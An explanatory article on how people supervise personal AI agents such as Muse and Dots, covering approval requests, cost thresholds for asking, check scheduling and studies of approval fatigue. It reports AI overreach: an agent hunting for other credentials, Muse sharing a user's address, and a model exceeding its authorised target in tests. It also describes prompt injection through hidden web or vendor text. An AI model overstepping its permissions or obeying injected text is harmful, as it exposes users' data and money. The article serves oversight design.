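# Human oversight of personal AI agents: when and how people should supervise or override them

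## Personal agents and the ways people supervise them

A personal agent, also called a personalised assistant, is an AI system that acts through one person's accounts and devices and adapts to that person. A chatbot can tell its user which flights go to Lisbon in April, while a personal agent can check those flights against the family calendar, buy the tickets and write to the hotel about a late arrival, all in the user's name. Human oversight means anything a person does to keep the agent within bounds, from deciding which accounts it may open to cancelling a booking it has already made.

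Until recently, the people with the most experience supervising AI agents were programmers, whose coding agents write software and run commands on their machines. In September 2026, Meta and OpenAI each released a personal agent for the general public, so people outside programming now have to supervise agents too. Much of the best evidence on oversight still comes from coding, and it only partly applies to personal agents. Programmers read commands for a living and can usually undo an agent's mistake by restoring an earlier version of a file. Most people don't have that experience, and they usually can't take back an email their agent has sent to the wrong person.

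### How a personal agent works

The core of a personal agent is a language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. The model cannot send an email or pay a bill on its own, but it can write a tool call, a request for other software to perform a single operation, such as searching for flights or sending a message. A surrounding program, which engineers call the harness, carries out the tool call and adds the result to the model's input. The model then produces the next tool call, and the process repeats until the task is finished or the agent needs something from the user. The *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, sorts security measures by much the same parts: the model, the system's guardrails and architecture, the harness and the tools.

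Supervision depends on the model proposing actions and the harness executing them, because a developer can then put a check between the two. The most familiar check is the approval request, in which the agent shows a proposed action and waits for a person to allow or deny it.

An agent's access depends on which accounts its user connects. It acts in those accounts with the user's authority, and the people and businesses it deals with may not know they are dealing with software. Some businesses object to agents. Amazon has blocked Muse, Meta's agent, from shopping on its site, arguing that Muse failed to identify itself properly, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026). Resy, a restaurant-booking service, has made clear that it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal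 AI agent*.

A language model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next unless other software stores it, so the harness saves notes about the user and gives the relevant ones back to the model later. In Meta's *Introducing Muse*, for example, the agent recalls which friends have dietary restrictions before it sends out dinner party invitations. This memory lets a user give shorter instructions, but the agent also relies more on things the user said once, perhaps weeks ago, and has forgotten.

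A personal agent can also keep working after the user closes the app, because it usually runs in the company's data centre and not on the user's phone. It might check apartment listings every morning or watch a bill for a price rise. Nobody is watching the agent during that time, unless the company has set up some other monitoring.

### Muse and Dots

Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026 for people aged 18 and over, according to SecurityWeek's *Meta Launches Personal AI Agent, Muse, Emphasizes Safety and Privacy*. Canada followed within weeks. People talk to Muse in its own app, on the web or in WhatsApp. Each user's Muse has a separate virtual computer with a browser, where it can fill in forms, book travel and negotiate for the user. Users choose which apps to connect and how much access to give, so they can let Muse read their email but not send any. Muse pays with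 single-use card numbers through Link, a wallet from the payments company Stripe. Meta keeps passwords and card details in storage that the agent can use but cannot read. Muse asks the user before it sends an email or makes a purchase, and a separate program called Sentinel controls what leaves the virtual computer. Basic use is free, and heavier users can pay $20 or $100 a month.

OpenAI announced its rival, Dots, on 29 September. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* describes them as "always-on agents". Each dot works inside ChatGPT, and it too has its own cloud computer and browser. It can connect to more than 4,000 apps and, if the user agrees, to the user's own laptop. TechSpot reported at the launch that when a dot does research nobody asked for, OpenAI limits it to read-only tools, which cannot send messages or alter connected apps. Follow-up actions go through separate checks, purchases need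 approval, and users must change passwords themselves.

At first, people with personal accounts needed the $100-a-month Pro plan to use Dots. On 2 December OpenAI opened Dots to Plus subscribers, who pay $20 a month, and extended them to the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) explains that the company could afford this partly because it had begun to route different tasks to different models, many of them cheaper to run than its best. This affects oversight, because a user who has learned to trust a dot with grocery orders may be relying on a different model when it handles a tax letter.

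Usage figures are clearer for Muse than for Dots. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up Muse and that a quarter of them used it daily. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, adds that shopping was the most common use, with an average purchase of over $200. Internal figures for weekly use are lower. According to The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*, a few weeks after the launch more than 3 million people a week were giving Muse at least one prompt, and more than 4 million were using it in some way. This suggests that roughly a million people a week used Muse without prompting it, presumably by reading or answering what it sent them. The nearest figure for Dots is a rough ceiling of over 100 million, the number of paying ChatGPT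 subscribers reported by the Chinese financial news site 东方财富网 in *ChatGPT付费用户突破1亿 OpenAI新智能体Dots扩大服务范围* (2026), but many of them may never have opened the feature.

### One task from start to finish

Suppose Ana, a mother of two, asks her agent to plan and pay for a week in Lisbon during the spring school holiday, for under $4,000.

She can first intervene before the agent has done anything, by choosing to connect her calendar, a payment wallet, and her email with permission to read but not yet to send. According to Axios, Muse also lets her limit a permission to one task, service or transaction, or to a period of time. A permission set in advance for a type of action is a standing rule, and its options are allow, ask or never. The $4,000 limit is weaker if she only mentions it in the request. The model will probably follow it, but software outside the model can refuse any payment above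 a cap, regardless of the model's output.

The agent then finds the term dates in an email from the school, retrieves from memory that Ana's son has a nut allergy, and opens a few dozen travel pages. It doesn't ask for approval, because reading changes nothing in the outside world. According to *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026), the redesigned ChatGPT app has a view of background work where users can monitor, stop or redirect what their dots are doing. If Ana sees there that her dot is comparing fares for the wrong week, she can correct it. This arrangement, in which the agent goes ahead while a person watches and can intervene, is called a human on the loop. It takes Ana very little effort, but it protects her only if she looks.

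Next the agent wants to ask an apartment's owner whether the kitchen is free of nuts, and then to buy four plane tickets for $2,300. Both actions reach other people, and the second spends money, so the agent stops each time and shows the user the draft message or the itinerary. This puts a human in the loop, because neither action can go ahead unless she approves it. She can also deny it or ask for a change. However, she can't see the forty apartments the agent left out. An approval request covers one proposed action, and by then the agent has already made most of the choices that led to it.

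Once the tickets are bought, Ana closes the app, and the agent monitors the price of the hotel she has booked for the last night. If the price falls, it can look up the terms and prepare a claim for the difference. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes a similar case, in which a dot notices that a television its user bought some weeks earlier now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. Ana sat down one evening to plan the holiday, but the request for approval may reach her in a meeting or on a bus.

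Once an agent has acted, its user can only try to repair any mistakes. Muse keeps a record of everything it has done and plans to do, and a dot's profile lists its finished tasks (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*). Ana might discover from such a list that the hotel room has one bed, and she can cancel it if the hotel allows. She can also disconnect her email and tell the agent to forget the children's passport numbers. But she cannot take back the message to the apartment owner, and if it contained the passport numbers, making the agent forget them won't remove them from the message.

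An override is any human decision that blocks, stops, changes or reverses what the agent does. Ana overrides the agent when she refuses a draft, corrects the dates or cancels the room. Refusing a draft takes a second, but she has to spot the problem in that second. She can take her time over cancelling a room, as long as the booking can be undone. Companies cannot simply have her approve everything. Meta's executives told Axios that people who must approve every small action may start approving by reflex, a decline in attention known as approval fatigue.

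### Where the harm comes from

Which of these points matters most depends on what goes wrong. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, by Claude's developer Anthropic, lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. The company wrote the list for its coding agent and took the examples from its internal incident log, but the reasons apply just as well to Ana's holiday.

Overreach, which Anthropic calls overeager behaviour, is an action that goes beyond what the user asked for, even if it was meant to help. In one incident a coding agent ran into a login error and, without asking, began searching configuration files for other credentials that might work. In Ana's case, the equivalent would be an agent that finds a dentist's appointment in the holiday week and cancels it to clear the calendar. Anthropic considers this behaviour tricky to catch because no hostile reasoning is behind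 it, and each step looks like sensible problem-solving carried a little too far. More capable models are not necessarily better at avoiding overreach. The day before it announced Dots, OpenAI held back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks and that the company had to weigh this against unauthorised actions. In a consumer case reported by TechSpot, Muse gave a user's home address, without permission, to a stranger on Facebook Marketplace and invited that person over.

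In an honest mistake, by contrast, the agent has the facts wrong. Anthropic's examples are an agent that mistakes a shared resource for a test copy, or someone else's branch of a project for its own. Ana's agent might send the itinerary to the wrong Maria in her contacts. Mistakes and overreach can be hard to tell apart from outside, and the difference may not matter much to the person who has to clean up. It does matter for prevention, because Ana would probably refuse if the agent asked to cancel the dentist, but she could easily approve an email to "Maria" without noticing which Maria it was.

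In a prompt injection attack, a third party hides instructions in a web page, email or file, and they divert the agent from the user's task when it reads them. The attack exploits the design described above, in which the model takes in both the user's request and a stranger's web page as the same kind of input, text. A holiday listing could contain a line, invisible to human readers, telling any visiting agent to forward the last ten emails to a certain address. Meta's *Practical AI Agent Security* lists the theft of private data and actions forced on the user's behalf among the likely results. The hidden instructions enter while the agent is reading, the stage at which Ana had no approval requests to answer, and cause harm later, at the first tool call that sends something out.

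A model might also have aims of its own, which AI researchers call misalignment. Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see this in its coding agent, though it tests every model for it. Anthropic's list leaves out a more ordinary problem for consumers, which is that the company behind the agent has aims too. Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale, and Osmonbekov points out that delegated shopping gives Meta more influence over which sellers people find. Nothing suggests that Muse steers its users towards sellers who pay. But if it did, users would be unlikely to notice from an approval request because, as with the forty missing apartments, they wouldn't see the options the agent had left out.

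Anthropic argues that the defence is the same in all four cases: block the action, whatever produced it. This works as long as the action can be checked against what the user authorised, so it fails when the user asks for something harmful. Suppose Ana is in the middle of a custody dispute and wants to take the children abroad without telling their father. Or suppose her grandmother wants to send a deposit by bank transfer to a charming apartment owner she has been writing to for months, who is a swindler. In both cases the agent does as it was told, and the person whose approval is supposed to prevent harm has asked for the harmful action. The grandmother is a vulnerable user, someone who is temporarily or permanently less able to judge or resist a harmful action, and asking for her approval more often would mostly give her more chances to say yes.

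### Delegation and its critics in the 1990s

People have argued for about thirty years over how much to hand to such software. "Agents that Reduce Work and Information Overload", published in 1994 by Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab, described programs that learned to sort email, schedule meetings and pick out news by watching and imitating their user. Her email agent compared each new message with earlier ones and calculated how confident it was about what the user would do. The user set two thresholds. Above the lower one the agent made a suggestion and waited, and above the higher one it acted by itself. Maes thought that trust had to grow with the agent's record, and she accepted that people would feel they had lost control if an agent was fully autonomous from the start. Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland doubted the whole approach. He had championed direct manipulation, in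 which people act on visible objects themselves, see the result at once and can reverse it, as when they drag a file into a folder. He wanted people to be able to predict and control software so that they would remain responsible for what it did. The two debated in public in 1997. Maes replied that computers had become too complicated, and their users too numerous and untrained, for people to do everything by hand, and that agents would work alongside direct manipulation without replacing it. Muse and Dots have settled the commercial side of that dispute in her favour for now, though the stop button and the record of past actions are closer to what Shneiderman wanted. Her design left open the harder question of where to set the two thresholds when a wrong guess costs the user $2,300 instead of misfiling an email.

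## When an assistant should stop and ask

An approval request takes the user's attention, so it is worth making only if it prevents a larger loss. Maes let users set that balance themselves by adjusting two thresholds. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research showed how to calculate such thresholds from the value of each possible outcome to the user. In a mixed-initiative system, either the person or the software can take the next step. Horvitz hoped this approach would combine agents with the direct manipulation that Shneiderman favoured.

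### Horvitz's thresholds

Horvitz tried the idea on LookOut, a program that read each email its user opened and estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something. The estimate came from a text classifier trained at first on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to a calendar. LookOut could then do nothing, ask the user, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment.

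Leave asking aside for a moment. The user either wants the appointment or doesn't, and LookOut either acts or doesn't, which makes four outcomes, each with its own value, or utility, to the user. The expected utility of acting is the average of the two outcomes in which LookOut acts, weighted by how likely the user is to want the appointment. Doing nothing has an expected utility of the same kind. The two are equal at a threshold probability, p*, and solving for it gives

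p* = H / (H + B)

An agent should weigh the harm an action would do if the user doesn't want it against the good it would do if the user does, both compared with doing nothing. If the harm would be nine times as great as the good, the agent should be at least 90% sure that the user wants the action before taking it.

An agent that can ask the user has a third option besides acting and doing nothing. A needless question usually annoys the user less than an unwanted action, but asking delays wanted actions, which makes them worth less. Asking is therefore best when the chance that the user wants the action is neither very low nor very high, so the agent needs two thresholds instead of one. Suppose a wanted booking is worth $10 to the user, an unwanted one costs $40, a question costs $0.50, and the user always answers correctly. The agent should do nothing if the chance that the user wants the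 booking is below 5%, act if it is above 98.75%, and ask in between. If it couldn't ask, it should act whenever the chance is above 80%.

The thresholds depend on the user's situation. An unwanted action is worse for someone deep in other work, so the agent needs to be surer before it acts. A user in a hurry loses more when the agent fails to help, which lowers the threshold. Horvitz found that people spent longer on long messages before they accepted help with scheduling, so LookOut waited longer to offer help with those messages. If the user didn't answer its question, it withdrew. When it couldn't tell which day a message referred to, it opened a view of the whole week and let the user pick. Horvitz's general advice was to do less but do it correctly. A personal agent can follow this by saving an email as a draft when it isn't sure about sending it.

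### A simple rule

A shorter version of Horvitz's comparison is enough for most decisions about asking. It is an illustration, and no product is known to use it in this form. The agent should ask when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the action is unwanted (one minus the probability in Horvitz's model), d is the chance that the person catches an unwanted action when asked, L is the loss if it goes ahead, and c is the cost of asking. If d is 1, the rule is the same as Horvitz's upper threshold.

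Take an agent that is wrong 1% of the time and a question that costs $0.50, which is a minute of someone's time at $30 an hour. The smallest loss that justifies a question then depends heavily on d:

| Chance that the person catches the mistake | Smallest loss worth asking about |
|---|---|
| 100% | $50 |
| 13.6% | about $368 |
| 5% | $1,000 |

The two lower catch rates come from experiments covered in the next section. At all three rates, the assistant should ask Ana before buying the $2,300 plane tickets. For a $300 hotel room that she can't cancel, it should ask only if she reads requests carefully.

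As people become less attentive, fewer questions are worth asking, even though the purchases are just as risky. A low d means that approval is a weak safeguard for that action, which therefore needs another safeguard, such as a refundable booking, a spending cap, or a clearer request that makes the mistake easier to see.

Even when the rule favours asking, asking may protect the user very little. Suppose the agent is about to transfer $10,000, with the same 1% chance of error and a 5% chance that the user notices the error when asked. The expected loss is $100. Asking reduces this by $5, which is well worth the 50 cents it costs, but leaves $95. If the remaining expected loss is too large, it is better for the agent not to perform the action at all. For example, OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) reports that Operator, an early agent that used a web browser on people's behalf, refused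 to carry out banking transactions or trade stocks.

Reversibility affects the rule through L. If Ana can cancel the $300 room free of charge before a deadline, a wrong booking costs her perhaps $5 of time, plus the full price if she notices the mistake too late. If the chance of that is 10%, L is about $35 and the agent can book without asking. This estimate has to reflect how likely Ana is to cancel in time, not just whether the hotel allows it.

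Ambiguity raises p. If Ana has two contacts named Maria and nothing indicates which one she means, the agent may have a 50% chance of picking the wrong one. Asking is then worthwhile if a mistake would cost more than $1, provided Ana answers correctly. She probably will, because "Which Maria?" makes her choose instead of just saying yes. When a task is ambiguous, the agent should therefore ask earlier, and ask the person to choose between options instead of approving an action.

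L should include losses to people other than the user. When Muse gave its user's address to a stranger, the user bore the risk, but an agent could just as easily give away a friend's address. The user deals with every interruption but suffers only part of the harm from a mistake, so a user who sets the threshold to suit themselves will tend to set it too high for everyone else. In its policy for Operator, OpenAI considered harm to others as well as to the user, how severe the harm would be, and how easily someone could reverse the result.

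The cost of asking also varies. Fifty cents may be right for a question that reaches Ana at her desk but far too low for one that interrupts a meeting. Trivial questions also cause approval fatigue, which lowers d on serious ones, and that reduction is part of the cost of asking them.

The least reliable number in the rule may be p, because the agent often has to estimate it. After a prompt injection, the agent treats the attacker's action as part of its task, so its estimate of p will be low when the true value is high. A fixed list of actions the agent must always ask about, such as payments, avoids that particular problem.

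### Where to check in a long task

The rule deals with one action at a time, but planning a week in Lisbon takes dozens of steps, and an early mistake, such as picking the wrong week, can spoil all the later ones. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) works out where in such a sequence the agent should pause so that the task is finished correctly in the least time.

In an initial study, eight people used existing agents for five tasks, including booking travel and filling a shopping cart. Seven of the eight disliked having to check only at the end. When something went wrong, most checked the result, went back through the steps to diagnose the error, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while it redid the rest. In one typical error, the agent's activity list mentioned 4 July but the screen showed 9 July.

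The formula adds up the time that this cycle takes. Suppose the person has verified everything up to step i and the next check comes after step j. If the time for each operation is the same at every step, the expected time to finish the task is

T(i, j) = C + P(no error) × V(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [ (m − i) × D + F + (j − m + 1) × R + V(m − 1) ]

with the sum running over every step m from i + 1 to j. C is the time to confirm a result, D the time to inspect one step, F the time to explain the correction, and R the time the agent needs to redo one step. V(j) is the expected time for the rest of the task after step j, if all later checks are in the best places. The first term is the cost of the check itself. The second covers the case in which everything is right and the agent moves on. The sum covers the cases in which something is wrong: the person inspects each step until they reach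 the first error, the agent redoes the work from there, and the task resumes from the last correct step.

If the agent gets each step right with probability a, the chance of no error after step i and up to step j is a^(j − i), and the chance that the first error after step i is at step m is a^(m − i − 1) × (1 − a). Zhou and colleagues find the best schedule of checks by working backwards from the last step. F, the term for explaining an error, does not affect the schedule because someone has to explain every error eventually.

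An approximation of the formula, which is not theirs, shows how the best interval changes as agents improve. Let e be the error rate per step. If the person checks every n steps and errors are rare, the chance of an error in an interval is about n × e. On average it falls halfway through, so the person inspects about n/2 steps and the agent redoes about n/2. The time per step is lowest when

n ≈ √( 2C / (e × (D + R)) )

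In one simulation, Zhou and colleagues assumed that confirming takes 10 seconds, inspecting a step takes 3 and redoing one takes 10. With those times, the best interval between checks is about 4 steps for an agent that gets 90% of steps right, 12 steps at 99% and 39 at 99.9%. A tenfold fall in errors makes the interval only about three times as long, because errors take longer to repair when checks are further apart. Their own calculations for a 16-step image-editing task put a check at nearly every step when accuracy was 70% or lower, and a single check at the end when it was 99%.

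They then compared their schedule with a single check at the end, using 48 people from a university community and a simulated agent whose errors they controlled. The tasks were shopping, image editing and a cooking video game, with 8 to 16 steps each. Intermediate checks cut the average time by 13.54%, from 265 seconds to 229, and 81% of participants preferred them. Most of the gain came from errors near the start, where the checks cut the time by about 29%. The checks cut it by about 2% for errors in the middle and made the task 4.5% slower for late errors. Each check also took 38% less time, since people had fewer steps to review.

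Participants were bad at guessing where they needed to check. Many considered filling a shopping cart trivial and expected few interruptions, but agents often failed at it. Six of each person's seven trials contained an error, so participants had more reason to look closely than most users do.

The model has two limits that matter for personal agents. It assumes every check is reliable, although people missed an error in 5 of the 40 trials with the first eight participants. It also counts only time, so it has no term for a mistake that cannot be undone. For an agent that is 99% accurate, the best schedule for a 16-step trip might be a single check at the end, after the agent has bought the tickets and written to the apartment owner. Zhou and colleagues propose counting money and risk as well as time when measuring the harm from errors, and requiring checks before high-stakes actions whatever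 the agent's accuracy. Ana's agent could use a schedule like theirs for reversible work, and confirm the dates with her before it reads forty listings. The p × d × L rule is the better guide before it pays or writes to anyone.

### Whether the agent has a reason to ask

A scheduler can pause the agent at a set step regardless of the model's output. If the model chooses when to ask, its training has to give it a reason to ask. In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) used game theory to determine when an agent's incentive to act alone matches the interests of the person it works for.

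At each step, the agent has a proposed action and chooses either to play (go ahead with it) or to ask. At the same time, the person chooses either to trust or to oversee. If the agent asks and the person oversees, the person can replace the action or shut the agent down. Otherwise the action goes ahead, even if the person chose to oversee but the agent didn't ask.

The main result is that an agent cannot make its user worse off by switching from asking to acting on its own in one kind of situation, provided the switch makes the agent better off by its own measure and everything else stays the same. An agent could then learn to ask less often without harming its user.

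The proof needs two assumptions. The first is that the interaction is a Markov potential game, in which a single shared quantity, the potential, changes by exactly as much as one side's payoff whenever that side alone changes its behaviour. The second, which Overman and Bayati call the ask-burden assumption, is that the person gets no separate benefit from being asked more often. If the agent gains by switching from asking to play, the potential rises by the same amount. The person's payoff is the potential plus a part that depends only on the agent's behaviour, and under the second assumption that part does not fall when the agent asks less. The person's total payoff therefore cannot fall.

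A developer can satisfy both assumptions by giving the agent and the person the same reward, with a large penalty for an unsafe action and small ones for each request and each act of oversight. These penalties correspond to L and c in the simple rule. But Overman and Bayati point out that with identical rewards the result is true by definition, because anything that benefits one side benefits the other. The hard part is writing a reward that accurately reflects what the person would lose.

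Weaker versions of the result can also be proved for cases where the interests only roughly agree. If the person's and the agent's rewards each differ from a shared reward by at most κ per step, the agent's switch to acting alone can reduce the person's total reward by up to 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ sets how much future rewards count. At γ = 0.99 that is 400κ, so a small conflict of interest at each step could lead to a large overall loss. An agent would have this kind of conflict if its training rewarded completed purchases because its developer earned a fee on each one.

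Overman and Bayati gave the game no way to stop an agent that doesn't ask, so that they could isolate the agent's incentives. Users of Dots, by contrast, can stop a running task if they are watching.

Overman and Bayati tested whether models could learn this behaviour, using 144 scenarios in which an assistant works with tools such as email, payments and smart locks. In one, the user tells the assistant to place a first trade on a cryptocurrency exchange without saying what to trade or how much. After training, the assistant asked in 99.4% of risky situations and 3.9% of safe ones. However, a second language model played the human, and the simulation prevented the violation whenever the assistant asked and this model chose to oversee, which amounts to setting d at 1 in the simple rule.

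### Whether agents ask when they should

OpenAI has tested its agents' requests for confirmation since it released Operator in January 2025. Before adding safeguards, it gave Operator's model 100 tasks of the kind it expected from users, such as making purchases and managing email. The model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance, 8 of which a user could have reversed within minutes. The other 5 included an email to the wrong person and a reminder to take medication on the wrong date. OpenAI then trained the model to ask before taking actions with outside effects and tested it on 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action. The model asked in 92% of the cases where it should have.

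Later tests separate the most serious actions from the rest. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) covers Operator's successor, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives results for several newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest in its family.

| Model | Payments | High-stakes messages | All confirmations or general category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator (January 2025) | not given | not given | 92% |
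| ChatGPT agent (July 2025) | 100% | 99.9% | 91% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 98% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | 98% | 99% | 93% |

Differences of a point or two mean little, because OpenAI may have changed the tasks or the scoring between tests. OpenAI considered the 91% for ChatGPT agent too low because many apparent failures were errors in the evaluation. Even so, the general figure hardly changed in eighteen months, while the models improved greatly at other things. At 93%, the assistant fails to ask before about 7 in every 100 actions that require it to.

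These models ask for confirmation because OpenAI trains them to follow a confirmation policy in their instructions. OpenAI can update the policy quickly without retraining the model, and outside developers can write their own. But following a policy is still learned behavior, so a payment system that blocks payments without the user's approval gives a firmer guarantee than a model that asks 98% of the time.

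An agent can also ask too many questions. OpenAI checked GPT-5.4 Thinking for unnecessary requests for confirmation, a fault its researchers had found in GPT-5.1 Thinking and classed as a form of deception. If a test doesn't penalize needless questions, an agent can easily score well by asking often, so tests should measure both whether it asks when it needs to and whether it asks when it doesn't.

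Confirmation tests also cover only the kinds of action their designers thought to include. GPT-5.6 Sol did well on them, but OpenAI found it more inclined than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what users wanted in coding tasks, though it rarely did so. OpenAI also ran a separate test that measures overreach directly, using difficult or impossible tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, while the newer GPT-6 Astra never did. A model could pass every test about payments and still fail this one.

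None of the confirmation scores includes d, the share of unwanted actions that the user catches when the agent asks. If an agent asks before 93% of unwanted actions and its user catches 13.6% of those, together they stop 12.6%. Asking before every unwanted action would raise that to 13.6%. If the user instead caught half of the unwanted actions the agent already asks about, the total would rise to about 47% with no change to the agent.

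## What people catch when they approve each action

Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that 15 of the 21 agent systems they examined, all in use in April 2026, asked people to approve actions while the agent worked. How useful an approval request is depends on d, the chance that the person catches an unwanted action when asked. In experiments, d has ranged from about 5% to about 76%, depending on what people saw, how common harmful requests were and how many requests they had already answered.

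### What the user can know at each step

Suppose Ana's agent is about to send the apartment owner a file called "trip details". The model writes a tool call with the owner's address, a short message and the file's location. The harness now has the exact details of the action, but Ana doesn't know about it yet. She also hasn't followed the steps that produced the file, and one of them may have copied in her children's passport numbers.

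The harness then turns the tool call into a request on her phone. "Send trip details to the owner?" is easy to read, but it leaves out what the file contains. More technical detail doesn't necessarily help. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examined 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files and found that approval requests show the command an agent wants to run, but not what it will do to the user's files. A request to run a setup script looks routine, for instance, but approving it means approving whatever code the script contains. Uninformative requests played a part in 31 of the reports.

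The description on the screen can also be wrong, since it often comes from the agent itself. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched people use an agent that works in a web browser. In one food order, the agent's log listed three items added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two.

To decide whether to approve an action, Ana has to compare it with what she asked for and any limits she set, perhaps days earlier. An ordinary approval request includes neither. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about how they make these decisions. They considered how risky and broad an action was, whether it fitted the task, how well they knew the agent and where it was running. They mostly understood what they could see,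 such as results and logs, but were much less sure what the agent did with their data out of view. The research institute Data & Society (2026) argues that companies often treat users as the safety mechanism without giving them the authority or resources to supervise an agent effectively.

Even if Ana checks a file carefully before approving it, the agent could rewrite it afterwards and the harness could send a version she has never seen. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) therefore want approval to apply only to the exact tool, file and recipient on the screen, with a new check if any of them changes. This prevents a switch after approval, but it doesn't help a user who approves a dangerous action despite seeing an accurate description of it.

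### How often people stop a dangerous command

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an experiment on whether people catch dangerous commands when they approve each action. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to use Claude Code, its coding agent, in an environment built for the experiment. The testers knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one approval request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved the command.

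The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, an automated reviewer that checks tool calls in the user's place, and it blocked 937, or 89%. The published counts are enough to work out how the two overlapped:

| | Automated reviewer blocked | Automated reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
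| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a command had needed approval from both the testers and the automated reviewer, they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. That is little more than half a percentage point better than the automated reviewer alone.

The 13.6% may not hold for personal agents. The testers were reviewing code commands, and none of their own files or money was at stake. Someone about to lose $2,300 might read more carefully. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful, and the commands were meant to be clearly dangerous. Anthropic's announcement doesn't list the commands, so readers can't judge how obvious the danger was. It also doesn't give the share of harmless commands that each side blocked in this experiment (the false-positive rate), which matters because a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

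Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it sells Claude Code and published the figures to explain why it was making auto mode the default. It did report some evidence from real work, using sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026. Among these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This avoids the problem of an artificial test, but nobody assigned users to a mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

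People can do considerably better when they review everyday actions in plain language. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 34 people from outside the software industry approved or blocked each action in a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. They blocked 59.6% of the overreach. But 7 of the 18 actions were overreach, so participants had far more reason to be suspicious than someone whose agent rarely goes wrong. The figure for a consumer using Muse or Dots could well lie between these two results, but no published experiment has measured it.

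### Approval fatigue

The testers in the Anthropic study also blocked a smaller share of the dangerous commands later in their sessions, falling from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The automated reviewer's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one planted command, so this comparison is between different people, and those who reached 50 requests may have been quicker to approve them from the start. Still, the drop is consistent with approval fatigue.

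Fatigue explains only part of the problem. Early in their sessions, the testers were already missing about 83% of the dangerous commands. If a company cut the number of requests so far that nobody got tired, the share of dangerous commands caught would probably go back up to only about 17%.

Data from ordinary use is consistent with the experiment but harder to interpret. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many people approve requests by reflex. The rate alone doesn't prove this, because most requests are for safe, routine commands. If one request in a thousand were harmful, a perfectly attentive user would still approve 99.9% of all requests. The approval rate is worrying only when considered with the experiment, which shows how people respond to dangerous requests.

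The same users reject 39% of plans, the outlines that the agent presents for approval before it starts work. They clearly pay more attention to a plan than to a single command, but they also have more reasons to reject a plan. They may prefer a different approach or think of something they forgot to mention, and changing course is easy when the agent hasn't done anything yet. The rejection rate therefore doesn't measure how many dangerous plans they would catch.

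Many people eventually stop answering requests. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks turned off. Automatic approval was a factor in 80 of the 290 reported cases that Zhong and colleagues collected, often because users would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests in a session. Salerno and colleagues warn that software shouldn't treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may only show that the user was tired. If Ana approves twenty messages in a row while cooking dinner, her approvals don't show that she is happy for the agent to send messages without asking.

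*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires, and it treats some mistakes as more harmful than others. Past a certain point in this model, sending the reviewer more actions makes the agent less safe, because the extra requests use up attention needed for the dangerous ones. An attacker could exploit this by flooding the reviewer with requests, so the model's best policy limits how many get through.

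### A harmless step in a forbidden task

Even an attentive user can't catch the dangerous part of an action if it isn't on the screen. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who wants an agent to check a company's supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the totals. The agent reads a vendor's note containing a prompt injection and copies the raw invoice rows into a file called "report". It then asks to send this file to the auditor.

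In one example, an agent asks to send a file to an auditor. The user has allowed the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is unremarkable, but approving the request would send the data that the user wanted to keep back. This is called a cumulative violation, because a reviewer can recognise it only by connecting the action to earlier steps. A local violation, such as sending a file to a forbidden address, is visible in the request itself.

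Their solution, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, is an approval screen with a monitoring program behind it. The monitor records the tool calls that the agent actually makes and ignores the agent's own account of them. It also keeps track of where each file came from. When the agent makes a new file from k inputs, the rule is

ancestry(new file) ⊇ ancestry(input 1) ∪ … ∪ ancestry(input k)

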